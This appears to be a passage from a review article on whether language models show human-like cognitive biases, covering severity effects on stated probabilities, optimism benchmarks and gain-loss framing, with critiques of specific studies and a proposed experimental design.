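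Information leakage is less convincing as an explanation of the severity effect. In the orchard experiments, the word "poisonous" gave no information about how many trees were bad, so asymmetric loss better justifies those higher estimates.

### Whether a less biased model decides better

If some shifts are reasonable, removing them will not always improve a model's decisions. Dentella and colleagues argue this in their commentary, saying that efforts to remove bias wrongly assume that cognitive biases do only harm and that a model without them would be neutral. In their example, a self-driving car is heading towards three pedestrians but could turn and hit one instead. A car biased towards inaction would keep going. Correcting the bias means deciding that the car should turn, which is also a moral choice.

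Other researchers' results support part of this argument. The smallest model that Malberg and colleagues tested, Llama 3.2 1B, had a framing score of only 0.10, but it failed to choose an option in a third of the tests. Choosing at random gave an even lower score. Removing biases can also reduce a model's general ability. When Huang and colleagues suppressed judgment biases in Qwen, its scores on general ability tests fell by up to 19 percentage points, although Llama's hardly changed.

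Consistent estimates can still be wrong. Suppose a dam's true chance of failing is 25%. One model gives 20% when the question is plain and 26% when the question mentions the town, while another gives 15% both times. The second model shows no severity effect, but its estimate is further from the truth in both versions.

The argument is weaker where a right answer exists and bias leads away from it. In Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles, the chat models that fell for fewer traps also solved far more of the puzzles. When severity changes a model's estimate, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, so researchers who reduce the effect should check accuracy as well as consistency. They cannot check accuracy on the disease problem, which has no correct choice, but a model that switches programmes when the wording changes gives a user little reason to rely on either recommendation.

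### What each view predicts

Four comparisons could help distinguish between the explanations. The last row of the table compares a mention of consequences that gives evidence about the event with one that gives none.

| Comparison | Human writing | Post-training | Famous problems and format | Informative wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model and its post-trained version | Both shift in the same direction | The base model shifts little, or the other way | No steady pattern | Both shift if both have learned how people choose words |
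| Familiar and invented scenario | Similar shifts | Similar shifts | The shift shrinks or becomes erratic in the invented one | Both shift, perhaps less if the model recognises a test |
| Direct answer and written reasoning | Reasoning probably reduces the shift | Depends on what training rewarded | Unpredictable, because the format has changed | The shift remains, and the reasoning refers to what the wording suggests |
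| Mention with evidence and mention without | Both cause a shift | Both cause a shift | Even a harmless extra sentence can cause a shift | Only the mention with evidence causes a shift |

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can help decide between human writing and post-training as explanations, but only if each is taken as the only cause. If the base model shifts as much as the post-trained version, post-training did not create the effect. Both could also contribute, with pretraining creating the sensitivity and post-training strengthening, weakening or reversing it. That would fit both *Instructed to Bias* and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*.

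Invented scenarios test whether models are repeating answers to famous problems, and Malberg and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of that idea. Testing whether format drives the shift requires the control version with a harmless sentence.

The views disagree most about what happens when a mention of consequences carries no evidence. If the answer still moves, the model is not using the wording as information, and a learned habit becomes a more likely explanation. A fair test must give all the relevant evidence in the question and say that a coin toss decided the wording, because otherwise the model could reasonably infer something from the mention. Even then, the explanations based on informative wording and on human writing are only partly rivals. A model may have learned from human text that wording is usually informative, then applied that lesson where it does not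 hold.

Comparing a model's direct answers with those it gives after written reasoning is the least useful test for telling the views apart. If the shift disappears when the model reasons first, the model may have corrected a habit, followed what its training rewarded, or reacted to a new format. The content of the reasoning may be more useful than the size of the shift, because only the informative-wording view predicts that the reasoning will mention why someone chose the question's wording.

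## Whether stated probabilities move

There is little direct evidence on whether models change a stated probability when a question mentions consequences. In the closest test, models seldom rated an outcome as more likely because someone wanted it, and the clearest cases came when models played sports fans. In a larger benchmark, most models scored as optimistic, but a model that overrates whichever outcome the question names would also score as optimistic. Nobody appears to have published the simplest test of the severity effect, which would give a model the same event and evidence with and without a terrible outcome.

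### Hoping for an outcome

*Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 for wishful thinking. The models estimated the chance of drawing a blue ball from an urn, of a hurricane hitting Florida, and of a team winning at American football or at quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. Each prompt gave the average result of simulations, which was 25%, 50% or 75%. A model free of wishful thinking should repeat that figure.

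The researchers then varied how welcome the outcome was. In the urn game, a blue ball could win the player $100 or $10,000, cost the player the same amounts, or have no effect on money. They also varied the role, giving the model none, asking it to imagine itself in the situation, or asking it to answer as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional living in Florida. Each model answered every combination ten times.

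Wishful thinking was clear in only two cases, both with models playing Taylor as a sports fan. When the simulations gave a football team a 50% chance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate averaged 66.5% if Taylor was a devoted fan of that team and 40% if Taylor supported the other side. DeepSeek V3 gave 62.5% and 33% for quidditch. In a few other combinations, the estimate rose for a favourite team but did not fall for a rival. The models showed no wishful thinking about the urn or the hurricane.

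One of the biggest shifts may have occurred because DeepSeek answered about the wrong team. When the simulations gave a quidditch team a 75% chance of winning and Taylor supported its opponents, DeepSeek answered 26% on average, close to the opponents' 25% chance. The same mistake cannot explain the results at 50%, where both teams had the same chance.

Even those results do not show that the models' own forecasts moved. The prompt asked for an answer from Taylor's perspective, and a devoted fan might well say 66%. A model playing Taylor accurately should give the same figure, whatever its own estimate.

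The hurricane questions come closest to testing severity. In the worst version, Taylor has decided to ride out the storm in a mobile home. Wishful thinking would lower the estimate and a severity effect would raise it, but the prompt had already stated the probability, so the model had little left to estimate. The version meant to make the hurricane desirable is also odd, because Taylor has paid to evacuate to a hotel far inland. Someone who had done that might feel vindicated if the hurricane hit, but would hardly hope for it.

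In a second experiment, Yongsatianchot and Marsella used only the urn, added six models and tried to draw out wishful thinking with instructions. One version told the model to let the character's emotions guide it where appropriate, and another added that the character felt really hopeful. Three models then gave a winning ball a higher probability than a losing one. Claude 3 Opus, for example, averaged 65.7% for a winning ball and 35.5% for a losing one. However, the instruction to be hopeful also raised three models' estimates above 50% in a practice round with no money at stake, and their replies mentioned feeling optimistic.

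The subject of a forecast may matter even when nobody in the prompt has a stake in it. Liu and Kirshner (2024), in *The Futures Too Bright*, found that GPT-4 was too positive when it predicted outcomes for individual people. The bias shrank when they presented the same data as a forecast about something other than a person. They attribute part of the bias to GPT-4's tendency to build a positive story from descriptive details, which are absent from a forecast about a ball in an urn.

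### Asking about the good and the bad outcome separately

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) tested 16 models from eight companies without giving them any role. They used inverted pairs, in which one question asks for the probability of an outcome and a separate question asks for the probability of its opposite. In one scenario, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. One question asks how likely the student is to pass the final exam, and the other asks how likely the student is not to pass. The 60 scenarios also cover topics such as home repairs, new shops and exercise routines. The researchers told the models to ignore whether an outcome would be good or bad.

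A model's two answers, P(good) and P(bad), should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama score each pair as P(good) − (100 − P(bad)) and call a positive average optimistic. Average scores ranged from −7.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Fourteen of the 16 models scored above zero, and the only other negative score was −5.1, for Claude Opus 4.6.

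The deviation disappeared when the scenario stated a base rate. For instance, when told that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants, every model repeated the figure. The average score over 15 such items was zero. This may also explain why answers to the urn questions moved so little. A model that can copy a number has no estimate to adjust up or down, whereas people in the orchard experiments saw the bad trees but could not count them, so they had to estimate.

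The score simplifies to P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so it stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that gives the student a 70% chance of passing and a 45% chance of failing scores +15. So does a model that gives a 45% chance of passing and a 70% chance of failing, though few people would call it optimistic. A positive score shows that a model overrates whichever outcome the question names, and a negative score shows that it underrates that outcome. Labelling the scores optimistic or pessimistic can therefore be misleading, as Cho and Koshiyama's own example shows. GPT-5.4 once put the student's chance of passing at 72% and of failing at 20%, which scores −8, so they describe the pair as pessimistic.

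Measuring optimism requires knowing the right probabilities, and these scenarios have none because they are invented. Suppose the student's real chance of passing is 70%. The model that answered 70% for passing and 45% for failing is then right about passing and overrates failing by 15 points. If the real chance is 50%, the same model overrates passing by 20 points and underrates failing by 5. The score is +15 in both cases because it adds the two errors, while optimism depends on the difference between them.

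An appendix gives the average answer to each kind of question for six of the models, based on a smaller set of runs. The last column below shows the good outcomes' average minus the bad outcomes' average.

| Model | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Score | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | −6.6 |
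| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Four of the six models rated the bad outcomes as more likely than the good ones, including three that the benchmark labels optimistic. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have opposite labels, but both leaned towards the bad outcomes by a similar amount. They differ in that Gemini's two answers add up to more than 100 and Claude's add up to less.

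These averages don't prove that the four models are pessimistic either. If the right average for the good outcomes were 45%, a ten-point lean towards the bad ones would be correct. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities and is nearly accurate about risks, but that assumes the right average for both is 50%. If the right average for the good outcomes were 43.4%, Sonnet would be accurate about opportunities and would underestimate risks by 7.7 points. The averages are more useful for comparing models, since all of them judged the same scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, favoured good outcomes by about 10 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

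The scores measure a stable tendency of the model rather than a response to one particular prompt. Rewording a scenario to be about "you" or a friend changed the scores by less than 2 points in the two models tested, and translating the questions changed them much less than switching models did.

Whether a model's stated probabilities move may depend on whether it can see its earlier answer. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden each were to win particular states in the 2020 US presidential election. GPT-5 answered in the role of 553 people whose age, sex, education and home state matched those of earlier human participants. The sum of its two answers for a state differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 percentage points, compared with about 25 for the human participants.

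In that study, GPT-5 could see the seven most recent questions and answers, so it could get the second figure by subtracting the first from 100. OptimismBench asked each question without showing earlier ones. The studies also differed in model and topic, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of seeing earlier answers. Still, anyone who asks for both probabilities in one conversation may get figures that add up to 100 and learn little from that about either estimate.

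GPT-5 was less consistent about combined events, where subtraction does not help. In 18.8% of cases it rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, compared with 58.5% for people. So a newer model still makes this error, which can look like a severity effect.

### What post-training changed

To see what post-training contributes, Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their post-trained versions in eleven pairs. The final column shows whether the sum of the two answers was closer to 100 after post-training.

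| Model | Base score | Post-trained score | Change | Total after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 | Closer to 100 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 | Further |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 | Further |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 | Closer |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 | Closer |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 | Closer |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 | Further |
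| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 | Further |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 | Further |
| Gemma-2-2B | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 | Further |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 | Closer |

Post-training lowered the score of all five models from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised the score of all four from Meta's Llama family. This suggests that post-training changes how much a model overrates or underrates the outcome it is asked about. Cho and Koshiyama say post-training sets the direction of a model's optimism, but the score does not measure optimism. The smallest Llama model's two answers added up to about 66 before post-training and 107 afterwards, though the change could have come from the good outcomes, the bad ones or both.

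Two of the five Qwen models had totals further from 100 after post-training than before, so the table also does not support the claim that post-training reduced bias in every Qwen model. Across all eleven pairs, post-training moved the total closer to 100 five times and further from it six times.

The base models already differed widely, with scores between −33.7 and +16.1. If every model had picked up one shared habit from human text, their scores should have been more alike. But some base models often failed to answer in the required format. Only about 60% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were usable, and 11% of those from Mistral's, so part of the differences may reflect which answers were usable. Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Llama's training rewarded helpfulness while Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness, but companies change many things at once during post-training.

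### When an added sentence is evidence

In another part of OptimismBench, adding one sentence moved estimates much further than anything in the wishful-thinking experiments without a role. A positive sentence raised the estimate by 13 to 15 points, and a negative one lowered it by 7 to 10. The gap between the positive and negative versions was 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Cho and Koshiyama treat this as susceptibility to framing.

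Much of the change may be ordinary reasoning, because the sentences contain facts about the event that a forecaster should consider. One sentence says that a startup's founder has ten years of experience in the industry, while its counterpart says that the founder has never run a startup. Others say that a student has already answered several practice questions correctly, or that a company's expenses are growing almost as fast as its revenue.

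The justified shift can be large. Suppose 40% of startups like this one succeed, and that 60% of the successful ones have an experienced founder, compared with 30% of the failures. Out of 100 startups, 24 are successes with an experienced founder and 18 are failures with one. Learning that the founder is experienced should therefore raise the estimate from 40% to 57% (24/42), while learning the opposite should lower it to 28% (16/58). These unbiased estimates are nearly 30 points apart, a wider gap than in either model.

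The models may still have overreacted. One positive sentence, which says only that the student now has a clearer sense of the exam format, is weak evidence but sounds encouraging. Nobody can tell how much of the 20 to 26 points was justified without knowing how much each fact should count. Models do not always handle evidence well. When Cho and Koshiyama gave five models evidence that grew stronger in steps, the models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons.

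A sentence about consequences can also be evidence about how likely an event is. "If the student fails, the scholarship will end" describes a consequence, but it also gives the student a reason to study harder, which makes passing more likely. A model that raised its estimate of passing after reading this sentence could be reasoning sensibly, even if it looked like wishful thinking. Asking about events that nobody can influence, such as the weather, avoids this problem.

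### Reading probability words

Many experiments on severity asked people what number they attach to a word such as "possible". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models about eleven such words and compared the answers with averages from 20 human studies. The models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave close to the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people.

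Petridis and colleagues also added up the numbers for opposite words, using the same formula as OptimismBench. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 for models and 85 for people. They point out that you cannot tell from such a total which word's number is off.

The study's prompts described no event, so it did not test the effect of severity and is useful mainly as a baseline. Models disagreed most about "possible", and people's readings of it also vary widely, so it would be a good word for testing whether a severe context matters. One could give models the French experiment on insomnia and deafness, changing only the name of the condition.

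There is some evidence that context can distort how models read words like "probably". Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked models to judge from a person's words how certain that person was about a statement. Seven of ten models turned the words into numbers much as people do. But the models' answers also depended on whether the statement was true, which should not matter when the question is about someone else's certainty. People were much less prone to this error. If a model's own knowledge affects how it reads "probably", the severity of the consequences might affect it too.

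The closest thing to a test of severity is Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker's *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (2025), a study of how chatbots interpret terms for medical risk such as "rare" and "common". Vanderbilt Health's *AI gets risk wrong in the clinic* (2026) summarises the results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the models took "rare" to mean up to 4% of people and "common" to mean up to 36%. The European Commission's guideline for drug labels sets these limits at 0.1% and 10%.

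The models left out a number more often when the medical issue was serious or the question sounded anxious. The researchers used 800 patient-style prompts, and in some instances the models left out a number more than 90% of the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI misrepresents medical risk terms*.

Withholding some numbers can change a chatbot's average answer even when its estimates stay the same. Suppose a chatbot's figure for "rare" would be 2% in half of its runs and 6% in the other half, whatever the illness. If it withholds the 6% answers when the illness is severe, its average falls from 4% to 2%. A study of severity therefore has to report how often the chatbot gave a number for each version of the question.

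### A direct test of the severity effect

A direct test for the dam would put the same inspection record in every version, with both reassuring and worrying findings. One version would say that a failure would flood a town, and another that the water would spread over empty land. The record should not state a probability, or models will repeat it. Researchers cannot simply reuse the orchard grid, because a model that can run code could count every cell, leaving no uncertainty for the severity of the consequences to influence.

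Each version should also come as an inverted pair, with one question about the dam failing and another, in a separate conversation, about it holding. If mentioning the town raises the first estimate and lowers the second, the model now treats failure as more likely. If both estimates rise, the mention has only made the model overestimate whichever outcome it is asked about. OptimismBench's score would not detect the first pattern, because a model whose estimates moved from 20% and 80% to 26% and 74% would score zero both times.

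In half of the prompts, an official should be waiting for the estimate before deciding on repairs, and in the other half, nothing more can be done. If the model's estimates shift because of asymmetric loss, which may explain the human effect, they should shift more when the official is waiting. A shift of the same size in both conditions would suggest that the model is reacting to the mention of disaster itself.

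The test would need many scenarios, because the shifts in people were often only about 3 points. With 60 scenarios, OptimismBench estimated most models' scores to within about 2 or 3 points, so a test of that size could easily miss a shift as small as the one in people. Four times as many scenarios would halve the margin of error.

Another difficulty is that models use the probability scale differently from people. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) compared people with eight reasoning models on 210 everyday inferences, such as whether traffic was worse than usual after an accident on the highway. At least 25 people rated each inference, and each model rated it 30 times. The models agreed with people about very likely and very unlikely outcomes, but people often gave figures near the middle of the scale and the models seldom did.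 The models' answers to a given question also almost always varied less than people's.

A small shift may therefore appear as an occasional jump. If a model answers only in multiples of five, its average can rise by 3 points if, for example, 60% of its runs move up one step and the rest stay the same. Researchers who took one answer per version of the question could see either no change or a 5-point change, and would need many runs to find the 3-point shift. Using evidence that points to a probability well away from 50% would also help, because a model that avoids the middle of the scale might otherwise jump from one side to the other.

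## Whether choices move when the same outcome is worded as a gain or a loss

Models that answer without reasoning first often change their choice when a question describes the same outcome as a loss instead of a gain. In the most direct test, all six models chose the gamble more often under loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points, as people do. Models that reason before answering may be less affected, but the main experiments behind that claim also varied things other than the gain-loss wording.

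### Four dilemmas, each worded both ways

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) reports 11,519 choices from six models, none of which reasoned before answering. Each of the four scenarios put 600 units of something at risk: people in a disease outbreak, equipment in the path of a storm, hectares of forest in a wildfire, or thousands of dollars in a reserve fund. The safe option kept a third for certain, and the risky option kept either everything or nothing. In the outbreak and storm scenarios, the risky option had a one-in-three chance of keeping everything, so both options kept 200 units on average. In the wildfire and reserve fund scenarios, that chance was between 10% and 50%.

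The original scenarios worded the outcomes of the outbreak and the fund as gains, and those of the storm and the wildfire as losses. With only these versions, a model that was more willing to gamble with equipment than with lives would have seemed sensitive to the wording. So the researchers also wrote each scenario with the opposite wording. In the outbreak, for example, "200 people are saved for certain" became "400 people will die for certain".

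Each model answered every version 30 times in separate conversations, giving 120 answers under gain wording and 120 under loss wording. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in all 120 gain-worded runs (100%) and in 46 of the loss-worded runs (38.3%). The difference, its framing gap, was 61.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52 to 70. The table shows the results for all six models, with gaps calculated from unrounded percentages.

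| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 |

When the wording changed from gains to losses, four of the models went from mostly choosing the safe option to mostly gambling. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash still usually chose the safe option, but gambled more often.

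The size of the gap also depended on the exact sentences. When the researchers paraphrased the original scenarios but kept the numbers and the gain or loss wording, the gap varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A figure such as GPT-4.1's 62 points is therefore specific to the sentences tested, and could be noticeably different with others.

Ordinary rewording can change a model's decision too. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on medical, legal and moral dilemmas. Paraphrasing a dilemma changed the decision in 11% to 23% of cases on average. Describing an option's consequences more vividly changed it about as often, in 9% to 17% of cases, while retelling the story to emphasise different values changed it in 36% to 47%. These rates count changes in either direction. A framing gap measures the net change, so random changes would mostly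 cancel out. Instability alone is unlikely to explain why all six models in Chandramouli and Gernand's study shifted in the same direction.

### Letting the models read more

Chandramouli and Gernand also tested whether more information would reduce the effect of the wording. In some runs, they gave the model the names of seven information cards, such as "Cost", "Timing" and "Worst case", and let it open up to two, three or four before choosing. Each card had one line about each option. The next table shows the framing gap at each limit.

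| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Every model had a smaller gap with two cards than with none. However, the researchers had decided in advance to treat a gap as small only if its whole confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two cards met that standard.

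It is unclear how much of the drop came from the information on the cards, because the change in format could also have affected the answers. Without cards, the model answered immediately after reading the scenario, whereas with cards it first chose which ones to open, then read them and answered in a second turn.

Most of the cards also favoured the safe option. In the outbreak, the risky programme would take effect two weeks late and might have unknown side effects. In the wildfire, according to the "Worst case" card, the gamble would probably lose all 600 hectares. Only the "Benefits" card gave the gamble an advantage.

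Information like this can shrink the gap without making a model less sensitive to wording. GPT-4.1 already chose the safe option every time under gain wording, so only its loss-worded answers could shift toward it. Without the cards, it gambled in 62% of loss-worded runs. If the cards prevented four in five of those gambles, it would gamble in about 12% of runs, and the gap would fall from 62 points to about 12. The actual gap with two cards was 11 points.

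Gemini's results show the same problem. Across all versions of the scenarios, including the paraphrases, its gap fell from 30 points with no cards to 8 with four. But in both conditions, the odds of a safe choice (the number of safe choices for each gamble) were about eight times as high under gain wording as under loss wording. By this measure, the wording mattered as much with four cards as with none, and the gap shrank because Gemini rarely gambled under either wording.

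The cards also described the outcome both ways. In the outbreak problem, "Benefits" mentioned the 200 people saved, while "Worst case" mentioned the 400 not saved. Seeing both descriptions might reduce the effect of wording even if the cards added no new facts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test cards that favour neither option and a two-turn version with no useful information.

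None of this explains why GPT-4o-mini's gap grew from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four. The format was the same at both limits, and most cards favoured the safe option, yet the model gambled more often under loss wording when it could read more cards.

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak described in terms of deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of those runs and GPT-4o in 66%, while both chose it at least 96% of the time in every other scenario. The explicit mention of deaths may have mattered. The models may also have recognised the disease problem, since in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing gap until the prompt named the experiment.

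### The comparison with students

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards, one at a time. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option in 69% of gain-worded decisions and 49% of loss-worded ones. When they opened more, there was no clear difference between the two wordings.

This comparison is seriously flawed because the difference could come from the topics or from tiredness rather than the wording. Every student saw the outbreak and the fund first, worded as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, worded as losses. The students did read less as they went on, opening all four cards in 54% of the gain-worded decisions but only 34% of the loss-worded ones.

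The students also decided how many cards to open, so those who read more may have differed in other ways from those who read less. Counting all 792 decisions together avoids that problem. In that count, 67% of choices were safe under gain wording and 56% under loss wording, but the topics and their order could still explain the 11-point difference.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. They report that conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, were highly sensitive to gain-loss framing, while reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, were not. They also report that people were less sensitive than the conversational models.

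But the experiment changed the outcomes as well as the wording. In one version, the choice was between an 80% chance of winning $5,000 and a certain gain of $3,500. In the other, it was between an 80% chance of losing $5,000 and a certain loss of $3,500. A sensible person could therefore choose differently in the two versions.

Ge and colleagues' measure of consistency reflects this difference. The score for a pair is 1 − |g − (1 − l)|, where g is the share choosing the gamble when the amounts are gains and l is the share choosing it when they are losses. The table shows what four kinds of chooser would score on the $5,000 question.

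| Chooser | g | l | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better average payoff | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the certain gain but gambles on the loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always takes the certain amount | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the choice is between gains, the first chooser takes the gamble because it is worth $4,000 on average. When it is between losses, the first chooser takes the certain loss of $3,500. The second chooser follows the pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found in people and still gets a perfect score. A low score means that someone tended to pick the same option in both versions, which is different from being swayed by wording. This may be why people seemed less sensitive than conversational models.

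The study gives better evidence that reasoning models calculate. Across all its questions, the leading reasoning models' choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the option with the higher average payoff. For the leading conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. Training in mathematical reasoning seems to matter, because a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for mathematics behaved much more like this agent than the ordinary chat version did.

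Asking models for an explanation was less effective than that training. A one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the payoff-maximising agent, but a mathematical explanation often helped less.

Calculation may not settle the disease problem, however. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so a reasoning model must choose between them on some other basis, such as risk aversion, and the wording could still influence that choice.

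*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) also suggests that reasoning reduces sensitivity to wording without removing it. Wang and Zhang put a life-or-death vote to 82 models from 11 families, which answered without communicating with each other. Anyone who votes A survives, while those who vote B survive only if more than half of the voters choose B. One version of the question opened with the personal safety of voting A, and the other emphasised that everyone would survive if most people voted B. Models chose B in 4.3% of runs with the first version and 68.8% with the second.

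Both versions involve survival and death, so this doesn't test gain-loss framing either. The change in votes may be reasonable. For someone who cares about other people, voting B makes more sense if many others will probably do the same. If everyone reads the same question, wording that encourages cooperation is a reason to expect more votes for B.

Wang and Zhang also compared runs with and without visible reasoning. The share choosing B rose by about 76 points without it (from 5.4% with the first version to 81.1% with the second) and by about 25 points with it (from 0.3% to 25.4%). The comparison was exploratory, and the two groups of runs may have come from different models. The researchers also limited replies to 1,000 tokens, so some models may have run out of space before answering, and they counted unusable replies as not choosing B.

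Reasoning doesn't correct every effect of presentation. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B gave sources with impossible statistics about as much weight as sources with valid ones, with or without reasoning.

A better test would give the same model Chandramouli and Gernand's mirrored scenarios with reasoning switched on and off. This would show whether reasoning stops the model's choices from changing when the same outcome is worded as a gain or a loss. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared reasoning on and off within the same models in five model families, but with moral dilemmas.

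### Whether more capable models are less affected

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that whether gain or loss wording changes a model's choices depends on the kind of question. They gave 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, asking each question 100 times. Ten questions were about beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample, and six were about preferences, such as whether to accept a gamble.

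On the belief questions, newer and larger models gave more rational answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. On the preference questions, newer and larger models tended to make the choices most people make, even when those choices were inconsistent. Claude 3 Opus did this on four of the six, Claude 3 Haiku on three and the older Claude 2 on one.

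One of the preference questions truly tests gain-loss framing. In one version, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the other, it has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the safe option leaves the model with $1,500, and the gamble leaves it with either $1,000 or $2,000.

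GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the safe option under gain wording and the gamble under loss wording in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B chose the safe option under both wordings in all 100 runs. Both versions were in the same prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately, so three models switched even though they could see both.

Bini and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improved their beliefs. The six preference questions also covered traits such as impatience and dislike of unknown odds, so the overall trend is only indirect evidence about framing.

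Prompting the models to answer more rationally did not solve the problem. Telling them to think like a rational investor increased rational answers to the preference questions by 4.3%. But on three questions about risk, summarizing the known human errors and telling the models to avoid them reduced rational answers by about 29%.

These models are old now, but Chandramouli and Gernand's results suggest that newer models without reasoning still have the problem. With no cards, GPT-4.1 had a gap of 62 points, compared with 41 for the older GPT-4o. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B, both newer than any model in Bini and colleagues' study, had the two largest gaps. Greater general ability alone doesn't seem to remove the effect.

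### How human-like the effect is

The effect mostly runs in the same direction as in people, who gamble more when outcomes are worded as losses. All six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested did the same, as did three of the four largest newer models in Bini and colleagues' study.

Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of writing text, is a partial exception. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave it a classic framing problem and their edited version of it. On the classic problem, Jev chose the safe option in 100% of runs under gain wording and 97% under loss wording, so the wording appeared to have almost no effect.

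The probabilities behind those choices changed much more. Jev also reports a confidence score, which for two options equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the chosen option. Its average confidence was about 90% under gain wording, which means a probability of about 95% for the safe option. Under loss wording it was 16% to 25%, or a probability of about 60%. Jev always returns the more probable option, so its choice hardly changed. If Jev had drawn its answers at random from the same probabilities, the framing gap would have been about 34 points. For the same reason, a test that runs a language model at a temperature near zero can miss a large shift in the probabilities.

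The effect reversed on the edited problem, where loss wording lowered Jev's probability of gambling by about 11 points on average, although Jev chose the safe option every time. A human-like shift on one well-known problem may therefore not appear on another.

The size of the effect is much less human-like. The gap between gain and loss wording was 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment and ranged from 27 to 79 points across the six models. It was only 11 points overall for the students who saw Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios, though the fixed order makes that figure unreliable. Under gain wording, the models chose the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs, compared with 72% of people in the original experiment and 67% of the students' decisions.

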